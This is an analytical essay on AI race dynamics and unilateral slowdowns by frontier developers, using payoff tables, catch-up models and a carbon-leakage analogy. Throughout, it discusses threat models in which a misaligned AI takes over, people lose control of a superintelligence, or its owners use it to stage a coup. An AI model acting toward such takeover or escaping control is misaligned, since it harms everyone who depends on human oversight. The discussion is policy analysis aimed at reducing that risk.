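A company can also support a common rule because it expects the rule never to come. It can get credit for caution while it trains its next model, and blame competitors, Congress or China for the delay. Until the rule exists, such a company looks the same from outside as one that would really slow down if others did. Its actions in the meantime are better evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed a training run, both without waiting for others. These steps required some sacrifice, though far less than a long halt would.

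A developer that will slow down only if everyone else does is setting a wider condition than the rival argument requires, and a wider condition is easier to use as an excuse. The developer needs restraint only from rivals that would otherwise take its place. In one version of the example, the careful developer lost 15 points to another American company and 5 to a more dangerous developer by slowing down. If the American company joined the slowdown and kept its own place, the careful developer would lose only the 5 points. Slowing down would then raise total risk only if the developer that stayed out had more than a 75 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. Amodei allows for such partial agreements when he writes that his three steps need not come strictly in order. On this reasoning, American companies that are well ahead of China could accept a common limit at home before Beijing agreed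 to anything.

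## The case that racing is the greater danger

A developer that won't slow down unless its rivals also do will keep building AI until they agree. Some critics think this creates much of the danger. Each developer that stays in the race to stop a worse one from taking the lead gives the others a reason to hurry, and developers in a hurry take risks they would otherwise avoid.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is bad even for the state that is likely to win. It defines a racing state as one that makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else. Such a state avoids whatever might slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. A country could reject racing in this sense and still build AI at a more careful pace, as Amodei wants, so the argument counts more against the slogan that whoever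 wins AI wins than against every developer that continues.

### How racing stops being the obvious choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then revise them three times. Each row below gives one country's payoff in the four possible outcomes. The rival country faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
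|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a country gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so it should race in either case.

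The first revision rests on three arguments about risk. One is that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and alignment research addresses only one of them, a takeover by a misaligned system. People might also misuse an obedient system, start a war to stop a rival from building one, or gradually hand over power to AI, and a series of smaller disruptions might end in collapse. The second argument is that these other dangers call for laws, treaties and new institutions, which take more time than a race allows. The third is that racing undermines safety research. Much of this research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or aims, and the tests are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

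These arguments lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, which makes the trap worse, but each country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

The next revision cuts the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is true only in a narrow sense, because racing is now as good as holding back against a rival that holds back, and still better against a rival that races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore go on racing.

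The gains from cooperation matter most. If countries that hold back can also share safety research and agree on rules, mutual restraint is worth 5, and the two are in an assurance game, where each does best to hold back if the other does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the exact threshold means little.

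They also take no stand on whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. By the numbers in all four rows, it should. They consider the case unrealistic, since no country is certain to race and each is less likely to if the other holds back. The case is much more realistic for a company. When Anthropic announced its delay, its competitors were already building frontier models, and it had little reason to expect them to stop.

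### When to hold back against a rival that races

The tables leave out the possibility, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote, that human extinction is far worse than a rival's victory. If a mutual race is bad enough, a country should hold back even if its rival doesn't. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out how bad a mutual race has to be for this to hold.

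In their model, two countries compete to build superintelligence. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of it. One that pauses is slower but can still win, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe. Let C be how bad loss of control is, compared with how good a safe victory is. If the winner takes everything, a country should pause even against a racing rival when

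C ≥ [s / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here s is the 85 per cent chance that a racing winner stays in control, and P is the country's chance of winning if both go at the same pace. B measures how much racing helps against a rival that has paused. In the paper's main example B is 1.5, so racing multiplies a country's odds of winning by about 4.5. This formula and a similar one for a rival that also pauses give the following thresholds for C.

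| Chance of winning at the same pace | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | always | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

A clear leader should pause alone if losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 90 to 67 per cent but removes the risk that it causes the catastrophe itself. The follower keeps racing unless it thinks losing control is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the leader pauses and the follower races. When two countries are evenly matched, each has much less reason to pause alone, because it could lose the race by doing so.

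In the model, a country that takes its time removes all the risk from its own system, an assumption that favors pausing. If extra time removed only part of that risk, every threshold for pausing unilaterally would be higher.

### Whether a small lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to reach a given level of AI capability could dominate everyone else, as supporters of racing often assume. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to build, because followers can copy or steal the leader's models and frightened rivals can sabotage its data centres. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, and better software does not by itself build the factories to make them.

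Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would be leading in. The United States might have the best model while China uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. The AI-driven drones that Amodei fears also require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as launching cyberattacks on weapons and infrastructure that the victim could neither detect nor recover from.

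The best reply is that AI may soon speed up its own development. If it does, a lead of a few months could grow to many levels of capability before followers could copy any of it, as Aschenbrenner expects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and that a country gains no advantage from AI it cannot control. This weakens the case for racing, but a country that expects its rival to keep control would still have reason to fear falling behind.

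Doubts about whether a lead in AI would be decisive weaken the argument against slowing down, since a country that fell slightly behind would have less to fear. They also weaken one of the main arguments against racing, that it could lead to war, because a country would have little reason to fight over a lead that wasn't decisive.

### Preventive war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why racing to build it would be so dangerous. If one country's AI could disable another's nuclear deterrent, the second country would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope that the war would stay limited.

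They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep its progress secret, which they think unlikely. Or China might believe that it could still win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because the United States gains little by racing if China can steal its work, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

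Aschenbrenner's plan to build a healthy lead and use some of that time on safety has a serious problem, because a lead long enough for that may also frighten China. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China, and cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack American interests before the window shut.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not end the other side's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and states might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large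 share of the world's advanced chips. This more cautious view is easier to accept, and it avoids most of the doubts about whether a lead would be decisive, because leaders may attack if they merely believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

A state might still try to race in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply that other countries would notice the huge data centres, the electricity they used and the movements of researchers. They concede that hiding a project would become easier if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. A hidden project would be less likely to provoke an attack, but it would be disastrous for any country that had slowed down because it trusted its rival to do the same.

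### The dangers of winning

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI system it had built. Katzke and Futerman point out that people who want to race already assume the system could defeat a great power's armed forces, so losing control of it would threaten the winner as well as the loser. The system's abilities would also have to improve very fast to give a decisive advantage, since other countries would otherwise keep up, and faster improvement leaves less time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a country would be to lose control.

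If a country won the race, the few people in charge of its system, whether company executives, officials or the head of a national project, would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals. They could stage a coup far more easily. Someone who wants the United States to win in order to protect democracy therefore has to consider the chance that an American victory would end democracy at home.

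Katzke and Futerman think democracy would be unlikely to survive an American victory in the AI race, but their argument doesn't support so strong a claim. Courts, elections and competing companies would limit what the leaders of an American project could do, at least until the system was finished. These limits are far weaker in China.

They also admit that a country concerned only with its survival might race anyway. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds the system. This is the rival argument in its simplest form, and it leaves out the possibility that China would hold back if the United States did. If American restraint cut the 20 per cent to 5, holding back would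 be the safer choice.

### A race that begins because people expect it

If the United States speeds up because it expects China to race, China may speed up in response, and each will think it was right about the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They did not think the two countries were truly racing in 2025. Rendall and colleagues still doubted in October 2026 that China was racing, and they fear that American talk of a race could goad it into one.

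That talk also affects policy at home. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race and can fix any problems afterwards. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing to China. OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them. Anthropic, which now wants tougher federal law, urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

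Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, though the evidence is more circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers, and in 2023 the government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance while keeping its strict rules on content. When either country relaxes its rules, companies in the other gain a new argument for looser rules at home.

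Companies have cited competition with China when opposing rules that have little to do with the pace of AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, and OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against restrictions on training with copyrighted material. Such cases give more reason for suspicion, but they do not show that the threat is false, because a company can mention China out of self-interest and still be right.

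But the race also depends on money, not only on what people say about China. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth was in the same shares. OpenAI, Google and Meta would still compete for customers and investors even if nobody in Washington mentioned China again, or if Anthropic closed. The argument about a self-fulfilling race therefore supports restraint by governments, which can still influence whether a national contest begins, more than restraint by one company in an industry that is already competing.

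### Slowing down alone anyway

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a mutual pause concedes that a unilateral pause would not work.

The director of PauseAI US, a campaign group, argued that even a lone American pause would make the world safer, because other countries would no longer have American frontier research to imitate and would need longer to make the discoveries themselves. The argument appears in the discussion below Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), an online essay against treating AGI as inevitable. *America First*, an essay on American and Chinese AI companies, argues that if Chinese laboratories advance mainly by distilling American models, they may be able to keep up but not take the lead when the Americans slow down.

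In the same discussion, Carl Shulman accepted that a pause could slow followers somewhat but thought they would still close the gap. He also expected most of the slowing to come early, when it would matter least. He compared a lone American pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. Roussel and colleagues' model supports part of his worry. A pause that let China draw level would turn a contest with a clear leader into one between equals, where both sides have the strongest reasons to race. The argument about imitation is also stronger for a whole country than for a company, because if Anthropic alone stopped, its followers could copy OpenAI and Google instead.

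The director also argued that every developer has a moral duty not to advance dangerous abilities, whatever the others do. Katzke and Futerman quote a more extreme version from the physicist Arthur Compton. When scientists considered whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

The strength of this argument depends on how much worse it is to cause a catastrophe than to fail to prevent one. In the earlier example where the rival's risk was 30 per cent, slowing down unilaterally cut the chance that the careful developer would cause a catastrophe from 7 to 2.5 per cent, but raised the chance that the rival would cause one from 9 to 15 per cent. The total risk therefore rose from 16 to 17.5 per cent. A developer that feels a special responsibility for its own actions could still reasonably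 choose to slow down, but one that cares only about total risk should not.

Some unilateral steps avoid this conflict. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country could give its alignment research to its rivals, since it doesn't want them to lose control of their AI either. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that shares safety methods can make a rival less likely to lose control of its AI while keeping its own lead.

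The remaining objection is that a country may have nothing left to bargain with once it gives up its lead. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* doubts that states will restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage, even under a carefully designed joint slowdown. Aschenbrenner would therefore negotiate only from an overwhelming lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes too much: that China would let the lead grow without attacking and then accept American terms, and that Washington would still care about safety once ahead.

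A country that paused alone would keep some bargaining power, since it would still have its chips, data centres and researchers and could threaten to resume. That threat would weaken as its rival caught up, so a pause meant to start negotiations would need to be short, with a set date for resuming work if the rival had not joined.

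## How long a paused leader stays ahead

A developer that pauses alone, whether to start negotiations or to gain time for safety work, has to resume before its rival catches up. Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead for safety work had already come up in the 2023 debate. Scott Alexander called this a "surgical pause" in Astral Codex Ten. In his example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West pauses for 1.9999 years. It gets almost two extra years for alignment research and still arrives first. In theory, the leading laboratory could do this without anyone else's agreement. Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to, though he did not find the promises equally believable.

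To use its lead this way, the leader has to know how long the lead is and when the danger begins. If China is only 18 months behind, a leader that pauses for just under two years falls nearly six months behind. If the leader pauses too early, it will have no lead left when, as Shulman argued, a pause would do the most good, and if it pauses too late, it will already have built the dangerous system. Supporters of the idea advised being very conservative about both unknowns, which in practice means planning around the shortest plausible lead, even though the real one may be much longer.

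### Leads in late 2026

In late 2026, estimates of the lead held by the top American models were under two years. Amodei wrote in a November essay, quoted by StanislavKrym, that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

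Estimates for open-weight models were at the lower end of this range or below it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

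The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. By those scores, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind, but on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities it was six months behind. It scored 162 on that index and was released on 23 October. A reader replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had been the first model to beat that score, on 23 April. The date of the comparison also matters, because a follower looks closest on the day it releases a model and falls back each time the leader releases another.

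A general score can also hide a weakness in one dangerous skill, and the same lead in months can mean a much larger gap in ability in some fields than in others. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, AI capabilities in cybersecurity double every five months. At that rate, a model six months behind has less than half the leader's ability.

Test scores cover only the models that outsiders can use, and American companies have held back some of their strongest ones. Anthropic withheld Mythos in the spring, and OpenAI cancelled a release in September. Holding models back makes the true gap wider than the public one only if Chinese laboratories release their own models sooner after building them. If American companies kept each new model in-house for four months and Chinese laboratories did so for one, the true gap would be three months longer than the public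 one. The true gap is probably wider, since Chinese laboratories publish many of their best models. But nobody outside the companies can say by how much, and an American company cannot see what its Chinese rivals are holding back.

Theft could also close a wide gap quickly, as Aschenbrenner warned. For this reason, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought.

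Today's gap is only a starting point for anyone planning a slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate the capabilities China builds with its own chips, researchers and data from those it derives from the United States through distillation, spying, smuggled chips and the use of American models. A follower that relies mostly on its own work would keep its pace after the leader stopped, but one that relies on copying would soon slow down because it would have little left to copy.

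### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this distinction into a mathematical model. Most of the paper is about agreements between two countries, but it starts with a leader that pauses alone. Capability runs from 0, for AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and never slows down. Its speed is

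dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0).

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which starts at a basic speed a, grows at rate γ as the follower gets more compute, and speeds up through φ because better models help to build their successors. The part after it is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap (10.6 per cent in Gan's main scenario), so the follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows.

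A simpler version, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed, shows what happens after a halt. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. Suppose the follower has stayed six months behind the leader and gets 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion. If one unit of capability is the follower's monthly progress before the halt, G is 6, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.133. Then u is 4, and the follower takes ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months, to catch up.

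| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, then slows sharply because it has to discover the rest for itself. In the full equation, where the follower's own research accelerates, a catch-up time of 12 months corresponds to an initial diffusion share of 81 per cent.

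Gan took the catch-up time of roughly 12 months from the AI Futures Project, which had also suggested a lead of four to eight months, and calculated how much diffusion would make those figures consistent. In the simpler version of the calculation, diffusion would have to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight. Nobody has measured the real share. Gan says the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of what any country can do.

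The catch-up time falls quickly if the follower does more of its own research. In each row below, the follower is six months behind when the leader stops.

| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Its own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months |
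| 0% | 100% | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader but learns nothing from the leader's work. It needs less than six months to make the progress that took the leader six, because it has more compute now than the leader had then.

Real Chinese laboratories may be closer to the middle of this table than to the top. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese laboratory's own research would run at a little over half the American speed, which is four times the speed in Gan's main scenario. On those figures, a six-month lead would last roughly six to eight months after a halt instead of 12.

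The table is even less encouraging for a single company, because its American rivals have plenty of compute and are only a few months behind. By Gan's formula, a company that stops when it is three months ahead of a rival with equal compute would lose its lead in about two and a half months, assuming the rival learns nothing from it.

A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by making itself harder to copy. In Gan's main scenario, halving the rate of diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese capabilities and is comparatively easy to stop. A company that uses a pause to secure its weights, as Anthropic said it would mainly do, may therefore regain some of the lead it loses by pausing.

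### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that only slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it still moves faster than the follower's own research. At a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. In the worked example, halving the leader's speed shrinks its lead from 6 units to about 2.3, where it holds. Because the lead is smaller, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12 if the leader later needed to stop completely.

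Under the same formula, a leader can recover its lead after a short halt. A leader that stops for three months falls from 6 units ahead to 3.5. Once it resumes full speed, the gap grows back towards 6, and the leader regains half of the loss in about five months. The lead recovers because the follower in the example depends so heavily on the leader. Against a rival that did most of its own research, the leader would regain much less.

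In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a plan in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. He thinks critics have attacked a cruder plan in which the company never restarts and fires people. A company that followed Irving's plan would risk a few months of its lead to find out whether others would join. It would have to decide beforehand how long to wait, and the wait could not be long among American companies.

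In Gan's full model, a leader at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research. It can cut that share to about 0.86 per cent without ever losing its lead, but at 0.5 per cent the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The limit is this low only because the follower's research is so weak in this scenario, and a leader close to the limit would have no time to respond to a surprise.

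Actual proposals run much less risk of using up the leader's lead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies move much of their compute from capability research to customers and safety work, with independent auditors checking how they use it. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Lifland expects Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout.

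Delays of this size might fit inside a lead of 6 to 12 months over China, but Lifland does not think they would be enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants the United States to seek a deal with China during a pause. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

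### Speed limits that backfire

Some ways of slowing down make a leader's own AI safer but the world more dangerous. Gan tests several rules that resemble proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A risk ceiling slows the leader whenever its monthly chance of catastrophe would otherwise exceed a set level. A lag makes the leader do its research with a model from some months earlier, much as Amodei's waiting period would. Gan also tests compute floors, which reserve fixed shares of the leader's compute for safety and customers throughout, leaving less for capability research.

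In the scenario, a leader racing at full speed with no follower has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk ceiling reduces this to 65 per cent, and the lag reduces it to 68 per cent. When Gan adds a follower that keeps racing, both rules raise the total risk above the 80 per cent of an unrestricted race.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Total risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Total risk if both develop to the end |
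|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Moves compute from customers to safety until safety has 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Does research with an older model | 87% | 97% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling and the lag fail because they slow the leader late, when its models are already very capable and each extra month is dangerous. The follower almost catches up, so the world spends longer with two very powerful systems, one of them unrestrained. The follower's share of the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag. Compute floors avoid this by spreading the delay over the whole period. A 12-month pause avoids it by coming at the start, before the models are at their most dangerous,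 and the leader then restarts with more compute and an extra year of safety research. The pause fails without that research. If the leader gives all its compute to customers during the pause instead, the total risk is 71 per cent and the follower overtakes it.

These results raise doubts about Amodei's waiting period, which resembles the lag, and about the risk ceiling that Lifland and colleagues in August called their best guess at the ideal regime. By December, Lifland preferred caps on research compute, which are closer to the floors that do well in Gan's scenario.

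A surgical pause puts the delay just before dangerous AI arrives, so to choose the right moment, a leader would have to know in advance how fast AI was going to improve. If the leader needs 18 months at full speed to go from automating engineering to surpassing all human scientists, Gan's pause works best at the very beginning of that period. If the leader needs 36 months, the best time to start is almost 15 months in, and even then the total risk is 49 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the 18-month case.

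All the large differences between the rules depend on an assumption about what happens after one country wins. In the table's middle column, the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI, perhaps by using its own to defend against the other's. In the last column, the follower keeps going until it builds an equally powerful system. The ceiling and the lag no longer raise the total risk in that column, but only because a race is already almost certain to end in catastrophe. The 12-month pause lowers the total risk by 5 points. A leader that cannot protect the world from a careless follower therefore gains little by finishing first, however well it times its pause.

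Improving the follower's safety work lowers the total risk more than any of the rules do. In Gan's main scenario, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. If it learned at the full rate, the total risk after a 12-month pause would be 62 per cent instead of 94, even with both countries developing to the end. If it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 per cent.

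## Where talent, compute and customers go when one developer slows

In Gan's model, the follower gains nothing from the leader's pause except time. A real rival could also hire the leader's researchers, rent chips that the leader no longer needs and sign up its customers. The rival would then move faster than if the leader had carried on. The leakage rate measures how much of a slowdown other developers undo in this way:

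leakage rate = rivals' extra progress ÷ progress the slowing developer gave up.

One developer's pause speeds up total progress only if leakage is above 100 per cent. Suppose that over some months the developer would have gained 10 capability points and its rivals 20 between them, but the developer stops and gains nothing. With leakage of 30 per cent, the rivals gain 23 points instead of 20, and the field gains 23 instead of 30. With leakage of 110 per cent, the rivals gain 31 points, one more than the whole field would have gained without the pause.

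Total risk can rise at much lower leakage rates if the rivals are more dangerous. Suppose each point a rival gains adds k times as much risk as a point gained by the careful developer. The slowdown then raises total risk when the leakage rate multiplied by k is more than 1.

| Leakage rate | Change in rivals' progress | Change in total progress | Slowing backfires if rivals' progress is riskier by a factor of |
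|---|---|---|---|
| −50% | −5 | −15 | never |
| 30% | +3 | −7 | 3.3 |
| 70% | +7 | −3 | 1.4 |
| 110% | +11 | +1 | 0.9 |

Leakage can be negative because rivals learn from the leader. In the earlier example, where a follower got 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion, the leader gave up 12 months of progress before the follower caught up. In that time the follower made six months' progress instead of the 12 it would have made if the leader had continued, so leakage was minus 50 per cent. The pause would speed the follower up only if staff, chips and customers moving from the leader added more than six months' progress.

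A pause could let a rival take the lead even if the leakage rate is low, because a rival that gains nothing from the pause still keeps developing AI. When Amodei wrote that not building AI leaves it to authoritarian powers, he had to assume only that those powers would continue. Leakage determines how much sooner they would build it, and whether the world gains any time.

### The comparison with carbon

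Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. When one country makes its companies pay for emissions, some production moves abroad, and lower demand for coal and oil makes those fuels cheaper for everyone else. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, estimates of leakage, the increase in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut at home, ranged from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent.

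Carbon leakage rates are higher when participants are small. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimated a rate of about 70 per cent for a carbon tax in Denmark alone. In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowered the estimated rate by nearly 5 percentage points. One of those studies found that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the European Union's efforts. A single AI company is more like Denmark than the European Union, since several competitors sell similar products under the same laws. This favours a joint slowdown among American companies even if China stays out.

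Researchers who studied carbon markets after they opened found less leakage than the models predict. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) found no evidence that national climate laws had increased leakage over two decades, and thought the long-run rate in rich countries might even be negative. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on international trade, but they did find one on investment, as companies put new money into places outside the schemes. This happened even in China's pilot markets, where the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. If the same happens in AI, a developer that slows down could keep its current staff and customers while new investors and recruits went elsewhere, and the loss would take years to show.

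The analogy with carbon leakage is imperfect. The danger of an AI system depends on who builds it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. It may also matter greatly who reaches a given AI capability first, while emissions simply add up. Most carbon schemes raise costs for companies that keep producing, which is far less drastic than a halt. Cleaner technology can spread from regulated companies to unregulated ones, but diffusion is probably stronger in AI, since few steelmakers get most of their progress from copying one competitor. The mean of 27 per cent therefore can't serve as an estimate for AI, and nobody seems to have made one. The analogy does hold in two respects, since leakage is usually partial and is worse for a small participant acting alone.

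### Researchers

In the best-known resignations of 2026, people left AI companies that they thought were moving too fast. Those who argue that a slowdown would help rivals expect the opposite, that ambitious researchers will leave a developer that slows down. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and then quit the industry, so no rival gained from the departure. The researcher said that people building AI privately believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

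OpenAI had already lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams, Axios reported in August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. If he is right, a pause can help a developer keep talent. But he gave no figures, and safety staff are the people most likely to welcome a pause. Engineers who joined to build the strongest models might react differently.

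Amodei believes that caution attracts recruits. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. These recruits also joined a company at or near the frontier. They may have wanted both to work on frontier models and to do it responsibly, and a long halt would take away the frontier work.

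The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, is better evidence of what staff would tolerate. The number of signatories has grown from 1,171 to 1,386, and they include people who build frontier models and people who study their safety. However, they asked for tools to slow the whole frontier, so someone could sign and still leave for a competitor if only their own employer stopped.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit these companies. If they went to universities or non-profits, rivals would gain no staff and the leakage rate would hardly change. But the companies would lose the people most likely to object when something looked wrong. This would raise the careful developer's own risk in the earlier algebra, which is close to what Karnofsky feared in 2023.

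Anthropic is slowing down by reassigning staff instead of letting them go. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in the preceding months. While these employees stay at Anthropic, they don't work on capabilities there or for a competitor. They might not stay for a year, though, because rivals can make them offers.

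Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers changed laboratories or countries because of any of the 2026 slowdowns. An American company that slowed down would probably lose more staff to nearby rivals such as OpenAI or Google than to Chinese developers, because moving between San Francisco laboratories is much easier than moving to Beijing.

### Chips

A developer that stops a training run still has its chips, or a contract to rent them. It can use them to serve customers, give them to safety researchers or let another company have them. Only the last directly helps a rival.

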